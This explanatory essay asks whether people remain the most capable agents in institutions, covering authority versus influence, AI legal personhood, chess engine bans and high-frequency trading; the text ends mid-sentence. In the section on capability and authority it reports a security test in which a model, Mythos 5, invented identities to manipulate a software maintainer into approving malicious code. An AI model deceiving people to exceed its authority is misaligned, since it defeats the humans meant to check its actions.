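# Whether humans remain the most capable agents within human-built institutions

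## What it means to be the most capable agent in an institution

An institution, such as a court, stock exchange, company or profession, is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines who may do what. People designed these institutions to be staffed by people. Judges, traders, doctors and managers held their posts partly because nothing else could do the work, an assumption nobody needed to write down. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, now do some of the same work. Whether people will remain the most capable agents in these institutions is therefore an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "most capable" means.

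### Capability, authority and influence

An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions. At an insurance company, for example, a claims handler, an AI agent that the company runs, and the company itself all count as agents. When a customer's kitchen floods, the AI agent reads the policy, compares the photographs with old claims, and proposes a payment of £6,000. The handler, who may settle anything under £10,000, reads the proposal and approves it, and the company pays.

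Capability is how well an agent performs a task, measured by results and not by rank. If the AI agent's estimates are closer to the real repair bills than the handler's, it is more capable than she is at valuing claims. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that binds others. The AI agent has none, so its £6,000 is a suggestion until the handler uses her authority to approve it. Influence is the actual effect an agent has on outcomes, with or without authority. If the handler alters only two proposals in a hundred, nearly every customer receives a sum that the AI agent chose, so it has more influence than she does. The company is better than both at spreading risk, which it does over a hundred thousand kitchens, and the policy is a contract with the company, not with the handler. But the company still depends on someone or something inside it to look at the photographs.

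Economists have long studied the gap between authority and influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Influence is slightly broader than real authority, because an agent can affect outcomes without controlling any decision. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing, and succeed with probabilities *E* and *e* respectively. If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be ruinous.

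The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 0.1 for a busy superior and *e* is 0.9 for a well-informed subordinate, the subordinate settles 81 per cent of the decisions, even though the superior holds the formal right to make all of them. The superior settles 10 per cent, and in the other 9 per cent nothing goes ahead because neither knows enough.

How much profit she loses this way depends on how closely her interests match the subordinate's. If *B* is the profit from her favourite project, and α (between 0 and 1) is the share of it that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, her expected profit before the cost of her own effort is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. With the numbers above, this is 0.91*B* when their interests coincide (α = 1) and about 0.51*B* when α is one half, even though the division of control is the same in both cases.

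Aghion and Tirole list conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps formal authority, including overload, urgency and having several superiors. An AI agent that produces two hundred proposals a day creates the overload by itself. The theory also gives firms a reason to delegate that may not apply to AI agents. A human subordinate looks harder for information when his boss is unlikely to overrule him, but there is little reason to think that software needs the same encouragement. This weakens the case for giving an AI agent formal authority, but it doesn't prevent real authority from moving to the agent.

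*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems gain power over what counts as known without any legal status, because people and organisations often treat their outputs as dependable even when those outputs are incomplete or false. An AI agent can also try to manipulate someone who has the authority it lacks. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a security test in which the UK's AI Security Institute saw an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, invent several identities and try to persuade the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code, which the model had no right to approve itself.

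### Companies and states as agents

A company or a state already outperforms any single person at most of what it does. Nobody can build an airliner or collect a country's taxes alone. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, applied a textbook definition of an intelligent agent and concluded that people already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. He did not measure how well companies perform against people.

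In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List uses a definition on which an agent represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions, and so can AI systems. List draws on social science to argue that group agents are real and not just a figure of speech. Economists cannot make sense of what firms do without treating them as pursuing goals, and if the best available theory of something requires an assumption, we have provisional grounds to accept it. The argument does not extend to loose collections of people, such as the pedestrians on a street, or to workers on strike, who act together while each remains a separate agent.

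Fourie describes an objection from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who holds that a corporation's actions originate only in its members, whose intentions it shapes and carries out. If he is right, a company is more capable than a person only because many people are more capable than one. That reading worked as long as people made all the decisions. But when an AI agent chooses a payment and nobody really checks it, the action no longer originates in a human member, whether or not corporations can originate actions. On either view, companies have long been more capable than individuals, and the important question is who makes the decisions inside them.

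An outsider may find it hard to see whether an institution's most capable agent is a person or a machine. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that courts treat a company as a single actor even as its managers, staff and shareholders change, and can hold it responsible for an employee's wrongdoing even when nobody knows which employee was to blame. A customer whose claim has been settled likewise has no obvious way to tell whether a person or a machine settled it.

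A legal person is any entity, human or not, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A natural person is a human being in law. The claims handler is both, while the insurance company is only a legal person. According to Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, most legal systems recognise natural persons simply because they are human, and grant the status to companies and similar bodies by law. Some legal persons cannot exercise all the powers that come with the status. In Fourie's example, a child holds rights but generally cannot enter into contracts.

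An AI agent is currently neither kind of person. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considered whether AI systems should be granted legal personality. It thought it unclear whether any were yet advanced enough to warrant this, as Legal Futures reported in *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. Even the Delaware draft bill for companies run by AI, which the law firm Fasken describes in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), would give legal personality to the company and make the AI agent its manager.

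### Five ways in which institutions select agents

Rules select among agents at five points, and the agent with the best results can fail at any of them, so the most capable agent does not automatically get the work.

Admission rules determine who may take part in an institution. A skilled driver who has never taken a driving test may not drive a taxi. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that since January 2026, California has applied its existing ban on falsely claiming a health-care licence to the providers of AI systems. A provider therefore may not use words that imply its system holds such a licence, however good the system's advice is.

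What an agent can do in an institution also depends on its legal standing. Software can find a flat and draft the lease, but the tenant who signs has to be a legal person, because otherwise the landlord has nobody to sue for the rent. Some American legislators want to keep AI from gaining that status. In January 2026 Cody Maynard, a Republican in the Oklahoma House, proposed a bill to bar AI from personhood, partly because he did not want companies to shift blame onto a machine. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri as states where similar bills have passed or are under consideration.

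Liability, or who pays when something goes wrong, also influences which agents an institution chooses, though less visibly. When a delivery driver reverses into a parked car, the employer pays and becomes choosier about drivers. In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review. The people and companies behind a machine therefore still pay for its mistakes. This may lead a company to keep a cautious employee to check the machine, or it may lead the company to replace the employee if the machine makes fewer expensive mistakes.

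Which agent counts as the most capable also depends on how the institution measures performance. From the same workforce, a call centre will promote brisk staff if it counts calls per hour, and patient staff if it counts the callers who never have to ring back.

Which agent is most capable can depend on the rules it works under. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested AI models in a small artificial market with four buyers and four sellers, changing only the trading rules. The models' private values and costs stayed fixed, and the possible gains from trade were always 120 per round. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed price and a central rule matches them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 100 per cent of those gains and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last of four models with 63.8 per cent. In a continuous double auction, where traders arrive in random order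 and either accept a standing offer or post their own, Claude Sonnet came second with 81.4 per cent and Gemini came last with 35.2 per cent.

These were 2025 models in ten short markets per combination, and no people took part. The figures describe the combined performance of eight traders running on one model, so they do not show that one model would beat another if the two traded against each other. But it would be hard to say from them which model was "the most capable trader" without naming the market. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) reports a simulation in which the same agents similarly gained or lost depending on the rule.

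The last consideration is who owns the proceeds. A bakery owns the loaves its baker makes. Arkansas now gives ownership of content made with generative AI to the person who supplied the instruction, provided the content doesn't infringe existing rights, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. An agent whose earnings go to someone else cannot use them to expand.

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) shows that ownership can change while performance stays the same. In its simulation, sixteen providers of route planning each had an exact copy made of their planner, and the providers and copies then worked through 64 tasks under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and collected its own pay. Under the second, the copy was extra capacity that the original owner licensed out and was paid for. Under the third,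 the copy was a successor that shared with the original a duty to do the work, and whichever did it was paid. The routes and completion times were identical in all three runs, but the number of economic participants was 40, 24 and 40 respectively. Every task succeeded, so the results don't show which arrangement would cope best with a bad copy.

Selection also starts before any agent reaches the market. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that institutions shape the kinds of AI agents that developers build, and calls the outcome a design choice.

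### Three claims about people

People who argue about humans' place in institutions often treat three claims as one: that people are the best at a task, that people improve a machine's result, and that people have the final say. One of these can easily be true without the others. A claims handler might value flood damage less accurately than an AI agent does but still catch some of its mistakes. Even if she caught none, she might still have the right to reject its valuation.

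The way to find out whether people are the best at a task is to test them against machines on the same cases, with markers who do not know which answers came from a machine. The cases should resemble the institution's real ones and, given Chupilkin's results, the rules should too. Job titles and licences are not evidence either way, because they only show that someone was admitted to a job or profession.

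Testing whether a person improves a machine's results requires comparing the two as a pair against the machine alone. If the pair beats the person alone, that proves only that the machine helps. Suppose the AI agent gets 10 claims in 100 wrong. A handler who corrects 5 of those but spoils 2 of the 90 that were right reduces the errors to 7. If she spoils 8, the errors rise to 13, and the customers would have done better without her. Her accuracy when she works alone is not enough to predict which will happen, because she has to tell the machine's bad proposals from its good ones, and that is a different skill from valuing a flooded kitchen.

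Having the final say is different again, because a legislature can grant it by law but can't make people better at a task that way. Statutes and company manuals usually show who has the right to decide, but Aghion and Tirole's model is a good reason not to assume that this person has control in practice. Better evidence would be how often reviewers overrule the machine, how long they spend on each case, and whether their refusals are upheld. Even a low rate of overruling is ambiguous, since the machine may be excellent or the reviewer inattentive. A manager could find out which by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops.

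The precise term for "people" here is "biological people", which excludes both AI systems and digital copies of human minds. The legal term "natural persons" is less clear because *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes to recognise some AI systems as natural persons, on criteria unrelated to birth or conception. On that usage, a court staffed entirely by machines could still consist of natural persons. "Humans" is only slightly better, since some authors also consider digital copies of human minds, which the word could be read to include.

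## Chess titles reserved for people

Computers now play chess better than people, and people probably no longer improve a computer's play. The titles of grandmaster and world champion still go to people because the International Chess Federation (FIDE), which awards them, bans players from using computers during a game. Chess therefore shows that an institution can stay human after machines have overtaken its members by forbidding those members to use them.

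### From Deep Blue to assisted play

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. IBM improved the machine's endgame databases and its function for scoring positions, and hired more grandmasters as advisers. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history of the project, the computer evaluated 200 million positions a second and was the first to beat a reigning world champion in a match at standard time limits.

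A one-point margin over six games didn't settle who was stronger, and IBM retired the machine without another match. In 2003 Kasparov tied matches against two programs running on ordinary commercial hardware. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, he wrote that such contests held little interest before 1994, when the computers were too weak, or after 2004, when they were too strong.

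In 1998, Kasparov introduced "Advanced Chess" in León, Spain, where each player could consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. He had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 in unaided rapid games a month earlier, but with engines on both sides they drew 3–3. Kasparov attributed this to the engines catching both men's tactical mistakes, which removed his advantage in calculation. The match suggests that engines narrow the gap between people, but no engine played alone, so it couldn't show whether the people were adding anything.

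A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess, open to any combination of people and machines, came closer to testing that. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who ran four engines on three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster, his highly rated partner and their computers. Two much more powerful Hydra machines had failed to reach the quarter-finals. The only machine that qualified without human help lost heavily to a grandmaster with a weaker computer, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

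Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with engines had beaten both chess skill and computing power. A four-game final is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but the machines' failures also support it, so people probably did improve an engine's play in 2005. In a 2017 interview, Kasparov still thought a person with several programs would beat the strongest program alone, though he added that it depended (chess24, 2017).

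### Correspondence chess with engines

Correspondence players may spend days on a move and can use engines freely, so their championships are a good place to look for a human contribution. In 1968, before engines were useful, Hans Berliner won the world title with 14 points out of 16. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship in 2022 with 9 out of 16, on a tie-break against three others. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, thought that technical matters had decided the title more than skill.

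Edwards disagreed, arguing that engines were weak at long-term planning in fixed structures, especially between the opening and the middlegame. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) described his new ideas as "computer checked but human inspired and directed".

The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and 126 of its 136 games (93 per cent) were draws. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of one competitor, the former champion A. S. Dronov, so no player won a game by outplaying an opponent. Ten people now share the title, each with one win, against Dronov, and draws in every other game. The other six players drew all their games, including those against Dronov.

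The organisers of the 34th final could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part and started with 15. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that players had finished 54 per cent of the games by August 2026, and that all of those games were draws.

The draws suggest that skill at directing an engine no longer matters much, since some of these finalists are presumably better at it than others, yet nobody won a game. But draws alone do not prove that people contribute nothing. A person's idea might improve a position without winning it, because the opponent's engine can still find a defence, and the final included no unaided engine to compare the players with.

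Interest has held up better at lower levels, where entries for the preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. The correspondence federation still gives its titles to people. Frerichs (2026), in *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026*, counted 841 new titles in fourteen months, including 27 grandmaster titles. But reserving a title for people is not enough to keep the play human, because a correspondence player has full authority over the moves while the engine may have most of the influence on them.

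### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The formula for a player's expected score in one game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect half a point each. For a player who is 400 points weaker, 10^(400/400) is 10, so E is 1/11, or about 0.09. At a deficit of 800 points, 10^(800/400) is 100 and E is 1/101, or about 0.01. The weaker player can expect one point in a hundred games, which could be one win or two draws.

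In the 2017 interview, Kasparov suggested that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, might have a chance against an engine in a ten-game match if he needed only one win to take it. If the engine were rated 800 points higher, Carlsen's expected score over ten games would be about 0.1. Even if all of that came from wins rather than draws, his chance of winning at least one game would be no better than one in ten.

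The 800 points are only an illustration, because a rating summarises results against members of the same pool, and people and engines have separate pools. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave predictions about games between engines unchanged, but would make engines look 500 points stronger relative to people. Subtracting a 2,800 on FIDE's list of people from a 3,600 on a list of engines therefore doesn't give a valid *d*. Connecting the pools would require many games between people and engines, which strong players now have little reason to play.

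The same problem arises in the 2005 reports. ChessBase noted that the amateurs had faced grandmasters rated 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.003 points a game. But the amateurs had American ratings and the grandmasters had international ones, and neither kind of rating measured how well a player worked with an engine.

### How FIDE keeps engines out

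FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) prohibit the deliberate use of electronic devices or any other outside source of advice during a game. To enforce this, FIDE searches players and analyses their moves.

The searches depend on the event. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) requires the highest level of protection for world championships and for tournaments with prize funds above €100,000. At these events, the organisers separate players from spectators, lock away phones and provide booths for checks after games. Staff may use metal detectors, thermal cameras and Bluetooth scanners. A photograph in Nair's *FIDE World Cup 2025* (2025) shows the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, being scanned at the tournament.

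The statistical analysis compares a player's moves with those an engine ranks highest. FIDE has approved one method, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, which combines three tests of how often the player chose the engine's top move, how often the player chose a move the engine valued equally with it, and how much value the player's moves lost on average. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the player's performance and what FIDE would expect from an honest player with the same rating.

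Without other evidence, FIDE presumes cheating in face-to-face chess at a z-score above 5.00, which an honest player would reach by chance about once in 3.5 million. For online chess the threshold is 4.25, or about one in 100,000. A score of 2.50 can support physical or other evidence. A player above the threshold who faces proceedings has to prove innocence.

The online threshold is lower because cheating is more common online. FIDE estimates that the odds against fair play at 4.25 are about 1,000 to 1. That fits a cheating rate of roughly one in a hundred, since 100,000 performances would then include about 1,000 by cheats and one honest performance that crossed the threshold by chance. The calculation assumes that every cheat crosses the threshold, which favors the method.

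Strict thresholds protect honest players but also make careful cheating harder to detect. A player who consults an engine once or twice a game may stay well below a z-score threshold of 5. Suppose this raises the z-score of a single game to 0.8. If the games are independent, the combined score grows with the square root of their number, so it would take about forty such games to reach 5.

FIDE can take away the titles of players it catches cheating, as well as ban them from competing. According to Chessdom, it revoked Kirill Shevchenko's grandmaster title in one such case and banned him for three years, with one year suspended.

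FIDE wants one fair play specialist for every 50 players at its biggest events. FIDE (2024) ties these officials' pay to that of arbiters, the referees of chess. The European Chess Union's *Guidelines concerning fees for the arbiters and members of the appeals committee* sets a fee of €1,500 for an anti-cheating officer at the European individual championship. At that rate, the four specialists needed for 200 players would cost €6,000, before travel, hotels and equipment. A tournament with a €100,000 prize fund can afford this, but a weekend event at a local club probably can't. FIDE's lowest level of protection therefore requires only one responsible person, who may have other duties, and one type of device. In the first phase, the measures are mandatory only for FIDE's world events and events that it helps to fund.

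Suspicion of cheating can also harm players. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, spent two years publicly questioning other players' online results. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records that experts working for its Fair Play Commission found Hikaru Nakamura's winning streaks consistent with normal play, and that Regan found no evidence of cheating in the online games of Nakamura or the late Daniel Naroditsky. Another player, David Navara, reported panic attacks and a 68-point fall in his rating after Kramnik's accusations. Kramnik denied making personal attacks and said that FIDE had ignored his offers to share his analysis. The commission asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. World Chess reported that FIDE suspended him and that he rejected the decision.

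In *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play*, Pein (2025) objected to the commission's sweeping powers, which go beyond those of the arbiters.

### Why the protection has lasted

One explanation is that audiences want to watch people. After Deep Blue's win, some predicted that the public would lose interest in chess, and others replied that people still hold footraces although cars are faster. Kasparov called the comparison spurious, because cars don't help people run faster while engines have changed how people play. He is right about training, but his objection doesn't refute the point about spectators. The more important difference is that a chess player can secretly use an engine during a game, while a runner can't secretly use a car during a race.

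Organisers behave as if audiences care whether play is unaided. ChessBase (2004) noted that by June 2004 the León tournament had dropped Advanced Chess and returned to unaided play. FIDE justifies its protection measures partly by citing the "marketability of chess". Yuri Garrett, then a FIDE fair play official, warned in ChessTech's *Trust was yesterday* that organisers who failed to deal with cheating would suffer commercially. These examples show what people who sell chess believe about spectators, but they don't measure what spectators want.

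Spectators may also care less about the players being human than about a close contest with mistakes in it. The 1997 match made headlines around the world while the result was in doubt. Engines of similar strength can provide a close contest, but they draw so often that one leading engine championship starts its games from unbalanced openings, according to The Spectator. Its columnist found engine-assisted correspondence chess too rarefied to enjoy. In FIDE's 2026 Freestyle Chess final, which was played between people despite the name, Carlsen won the decisive game from a lost position (FIDE, 2026). An engine would not have let him recover. On either explanation, spectators want something other than the best possible moves.

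Another explanation is that few people lose income when FIDE excludes the stronger player. An engine's owner could win prize money, which also tempts people to cheat, but nobody outside the game needs better moves. IBM wanted publicity from Deep Blue and closed the project once it had it. Companies that sell engines can sell them to players for training, so a ban during games costs them little. No large industry therefore has a reason to press FIDE to admit machines.

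Both explanations are needed. If the only reason for excluding engines were that doing so had little downside, an organiser could still have drawn the crowds away with tournaments open to engines, and the 2005 event had substantial prize money to attract competitors. An audience's preference for watching people would not protect human players where the result mattered to someone else. If two companies settled a lawsuit by a game of chess, each would want an engine to play for it, even if the public preferred a grandmaster.

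Live theatre and most sports meet both conditions. Stock exchanges meet neither, because sellers rarely care who is buying and slower traders lose money. Some patients would rather see a human doctor, but they are the ones harmed by a wrong diagnosis. The insurance customer with the flooded kitchen wants the right sum quickly, and her insurer pays for slow or inaccurate work. A ban on machine help would also be much harder to enforce in these institutions than in chess. FIDE has to search a few hundred people during a tournament, while an insurance regulator would have to watch every claims office on every working day.

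## Stock exchange rules that reward speed

Stock exchanges let registered firms connect trading programs to the market, whereas chess organisers search players for computers. The rule that decides who gets a trade favours whichever agent reacts fastest, and exchanges already used it when all traders were human. People still arranged most financial transactions in the early 2000s, but programs have since taken over the fastest part of the work completely.

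### How an order book chooses between traders

Most large exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A limit order specifies a share, a quantity, a direction (buy or sell) and the worst price the trader will accept. The book is the list of limit orders that are still unmatched. Traders may send or cancel orders at any moment, and the exchange's computer handles these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

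Suppose three people are selling shares in the same company. Carol has been offering 100 shares at £10.03 since nine o'clock, Anna offered 100 at £10.02 at ten, and Ben offered 100 at £10.02 two seconds after Anna. A buyer now asks for 150 shares at up to £10.02. Under a rule called price-time priority, the exchange ranks offers by price and breaks ties by time. Anna therefore sells all 100 of her shares and Ben sells 50. Carol has waited longest but sells nothing because her price is too high. If the buyer had asked for 250 shares, the unfilled 50 would have joined the order book as an offer to buy at £10.02.

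Speed matters most when a price goes out of date. Suppose a futures contract on the whole market jumps in Chicago, and everyone watching can tell that Anna's shares are now worth £10.06. Whoever buys all 100 at £10.02 makes £4. Anna tries to cancel her offer while ten other traders try to buy. If her cancellation arrives first, she loses nothing. Otherwise, the trader whose order arrives first makes the whole £4 and the other nine get nothing, however close behind they were. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it.

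Firms racing to trade at an outdated price don't need to know anything their competitors don't. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, explain that one firm would still profit even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had the same equipment, because the exchange has to process one message first. If six equally fast firms compete and one of them posted the outdated price, that firm will on average cancel in time in one race out of six and lose the other five. A slow firm will lose every time. Firms that post prices have to recover these losses by selling a little higher and buying a little lower, so other investors pay for the races.

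Trading floors used versions of the same rule when people did the trading. Nobody on a floor could tell which of two brokers had spoken first if they spoke within a tenth of a second of each other, but a computer can order two messages that arrive a millionth of a second apart. Exchanges therefore didn't need a new rule to replace people, because the old one began to favor machines once they could take part.

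### Trading races in London

Ordinary order book records leave out traders who lose a race, because an order that arrives too late never changes the book. To include them, Aquilina and colleagues used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to failed orders. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where two of the three researchers worked, obtained the data under its legal powers. The data contain 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

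The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The participants could all be trying to buy, or all to sell, or some could be trying to cancel orders. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The researchers set this window by adding the exchange's processing time, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the 29 microseconds that the fastest firms needed to respond, and they capped the total at 500 microseconds.

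An average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races the later message won, because small random delays inside the exchange's system were larger than the gap between the two messages. The races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for 22 per cent of its daily trading volume.

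The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races lost money within a second. The researchers put the combined cost of races at roughly 0.005 per cent of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. They estimated that trading would be 17 per cent cheaper without races, and that the prizes total about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide.

The worldwide figure is the least certain, since it extends one exchange's results to all the others. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the length of the window the researchers use. Budish had already proposed a replacement for the order book, so he had some stake in the problem being large. The finding that races are frequent and extremely short is much more certain, because it comes directly from the exchange's timestamps.

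Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They made about 80 per cent of the trades that accepted someone else's posted price, and firms outside the six had posted 58 per cent of the prices accepted. The data identify firms and trading desks but don't record whether a person or a program sent each message. However, the races were too short for a person to react. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light, which is 400 times as long as the longest race window.

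The most advanced AI models are also too slow to win these races. A language model that takes a second to answer would submit its order long after the race had ended. Recognising the opportunity takes little intelligence, and firms build their algorithms directly into hardware to save time. An institution that ranks agents by arrival time therefore favours a narrow program on fast equipment over a far more capable system that takes longer to respond.

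### How much of the market is automated

The fastest trader wins about a fifth of the trading volume in these shares, but algorithms also handle much of the rest. The TRADE's *ESMA issues algorithmic trading-focused briefing* reports that automated execution was still growing in European share and derivatives markets in 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, refers to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026), but neither source gives a percentage.

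The percentage of trading that is algorithmic would also be hard to interpret. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the regulator counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any parameter of an order other than where to send it, even when people intervene. A fund manager who spends a month deciding to buy shares in a shipping company and then lets a program choose the minute to buy is in the same category as a sniping program. People could therefore still be making many of the decisions about what to own even if the percentage were high. A high percentage would also be weak evidence of AI use, because a program can split a large order into small ones without machine learning.

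### Auctions ten times a second

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect messages for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which every trade takes place at a single price, instead of handling messages one by one.

Anna would usually have some time after the news to cancel her order before the next auction. If she didn't, all ten buyers would be in the same auction, each wanting 100 shares at up to £10.06 a share, with only 100 for sale. Arriving early would no longer help any of them, so they would have to outbid each other, and Anna would get about £10.06 a share, roughly what her shares were worth.

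Regular auctions would also make a small lead matter much less often. Suppose one firm reacts 100 microseconds sooner than another, and the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds (100,000 microseconds). The faster firm can act alone only if the news comes just early enough for it to meet the deadline but too late for its rival. That window is 100 microseconds long, or 0.1 per cent of each interval. If the 537 daily races in a FTSE 100 share came at random times, the lead would decide about one race every two days. In a continuous market, it can decide every race between the two firms.

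But auctions at this pace would not bring human traders back. Someone who needs 200 milliseconds to react would miss the next two auctions after every piece of news, while the machines would be in time for the first. With an auction every ten seconds, a lead of 200 milliseconds would matter only 2 per cent of the time, but a person who had to read and understand the news would need far longer than 200 milliseconds. By making machines compete on price, the proposal changes which of them do well, much as a change of trading rules reordered the AI models in Chupilkin's simulation.

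When Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) sent an earlier version of the work to the American futures regulator, they added an argument about stability. Continuous markets are implicitly designed as if computers were infinitely fast. Because they aren't, a burst of messages can create a backlog. Batching gives the exchange time to process the messages. The economists also expected batching to increase the number of shares on offer near the current price, which should make sudden small crashes less likely.

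### Why exchanges have kept the old rule

Defenders of high-frequency trading say that it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to buy and sell, as Romero (2015) notes in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for the industry, called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Aquilina and colleagues agree that trading became cheaper after computers replaced people, and that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about the cost of races. However, most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds, so the benefits of electronic trading are weak evidence that this competition is beneficial.

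An exchange that switched to auctions on its own would also face a practical difficulty. The same American share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a buyer who has to wait for the next auction on one can trade immediately on another. American rules on trading across several venues further complicate the switch. *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions*, by Budish and his co-authors, suggests a modified design to deal with this and acknowledges open questions.

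Exchanges also have a commercial reason to resist changing the design, because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own. An exchange that made speed unimportant would destroy demand for both. The investment firm a16z crypto, summarising a talk by Budish, says that modern exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees, and that this affects their willingness to change the design. The exchanges are therefore not neutral judges of the objections, though the objections may still be right.

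Some operators have proposed a smaller change, called a speed bump, which briefly delays incoming orders before they reach the order book. Aquilina and colleagues list five such proposals from 2015 to 2019, including one from the London Metal Exchange, and note that regulators have reached no broad consensus on what to do about speed. Delaying every message equally would not change the order in which they arrive. So to protect Anna, the exchange would have to delay her cancellation less than the buyers' orders, or reprice her offer for her.

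The London data give some reason to doubt that a very short speed bump would help slower sellers much. Cancellations won only about a tenth of the races, and in at least half of all races nobody tried to cancel within a millisecond of the start. A delay of that length would mainly help sellers who already had fast equipment. But some slower sellers may have been about to cancel when they learned that their shares had already sold, so the figures probably understate how many could have benefited from the extra time. Comparing trading costs before and after an exchange introduced a speed bump would be a better test than these race figures.

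### Who answers for a machine's trades

A trading program can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so regulators hold the firm that connects it to the market responsible. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have financial checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, even when a customer is trading. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

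The European equivalent is Article 17 of the EU's investment services directive, MiFID II. It requires firms to test, monitor and set limits on their trading systems, and to tell regulators that they use algorithms. Regulators may demand a description of a firm's strategies. A firm that lets clients trade through its connection must have controls in place and remains responsible for what those clients do.

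Other rules cover the people who build and oversee the programs. American firms must register staff who design or significantly modify trading algorithms, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. The EU's detailed standard, *General Organisational Requirements*, says that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported that, while the EU was preparing its rules, ESMA proposed that firms' records should name the person in charge of each algorithm. These rules license the people and the firm, but they don't require a licence for the program itself or proof that a person could trade as well as it does.

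Exchanges can also halt trading in a share whose price moves too sharply, and EU law requires them to be able to slow the flow of orders when their systems approach capacity. A halt gives people minutes to find out what has gone wrong, but prevents everyone else from trading in the meantime.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 shows why the rules require automatic limits instead of relying on people watching a screen. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back to 2003, when the firm stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system without testing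 whether Power Peg still worked.

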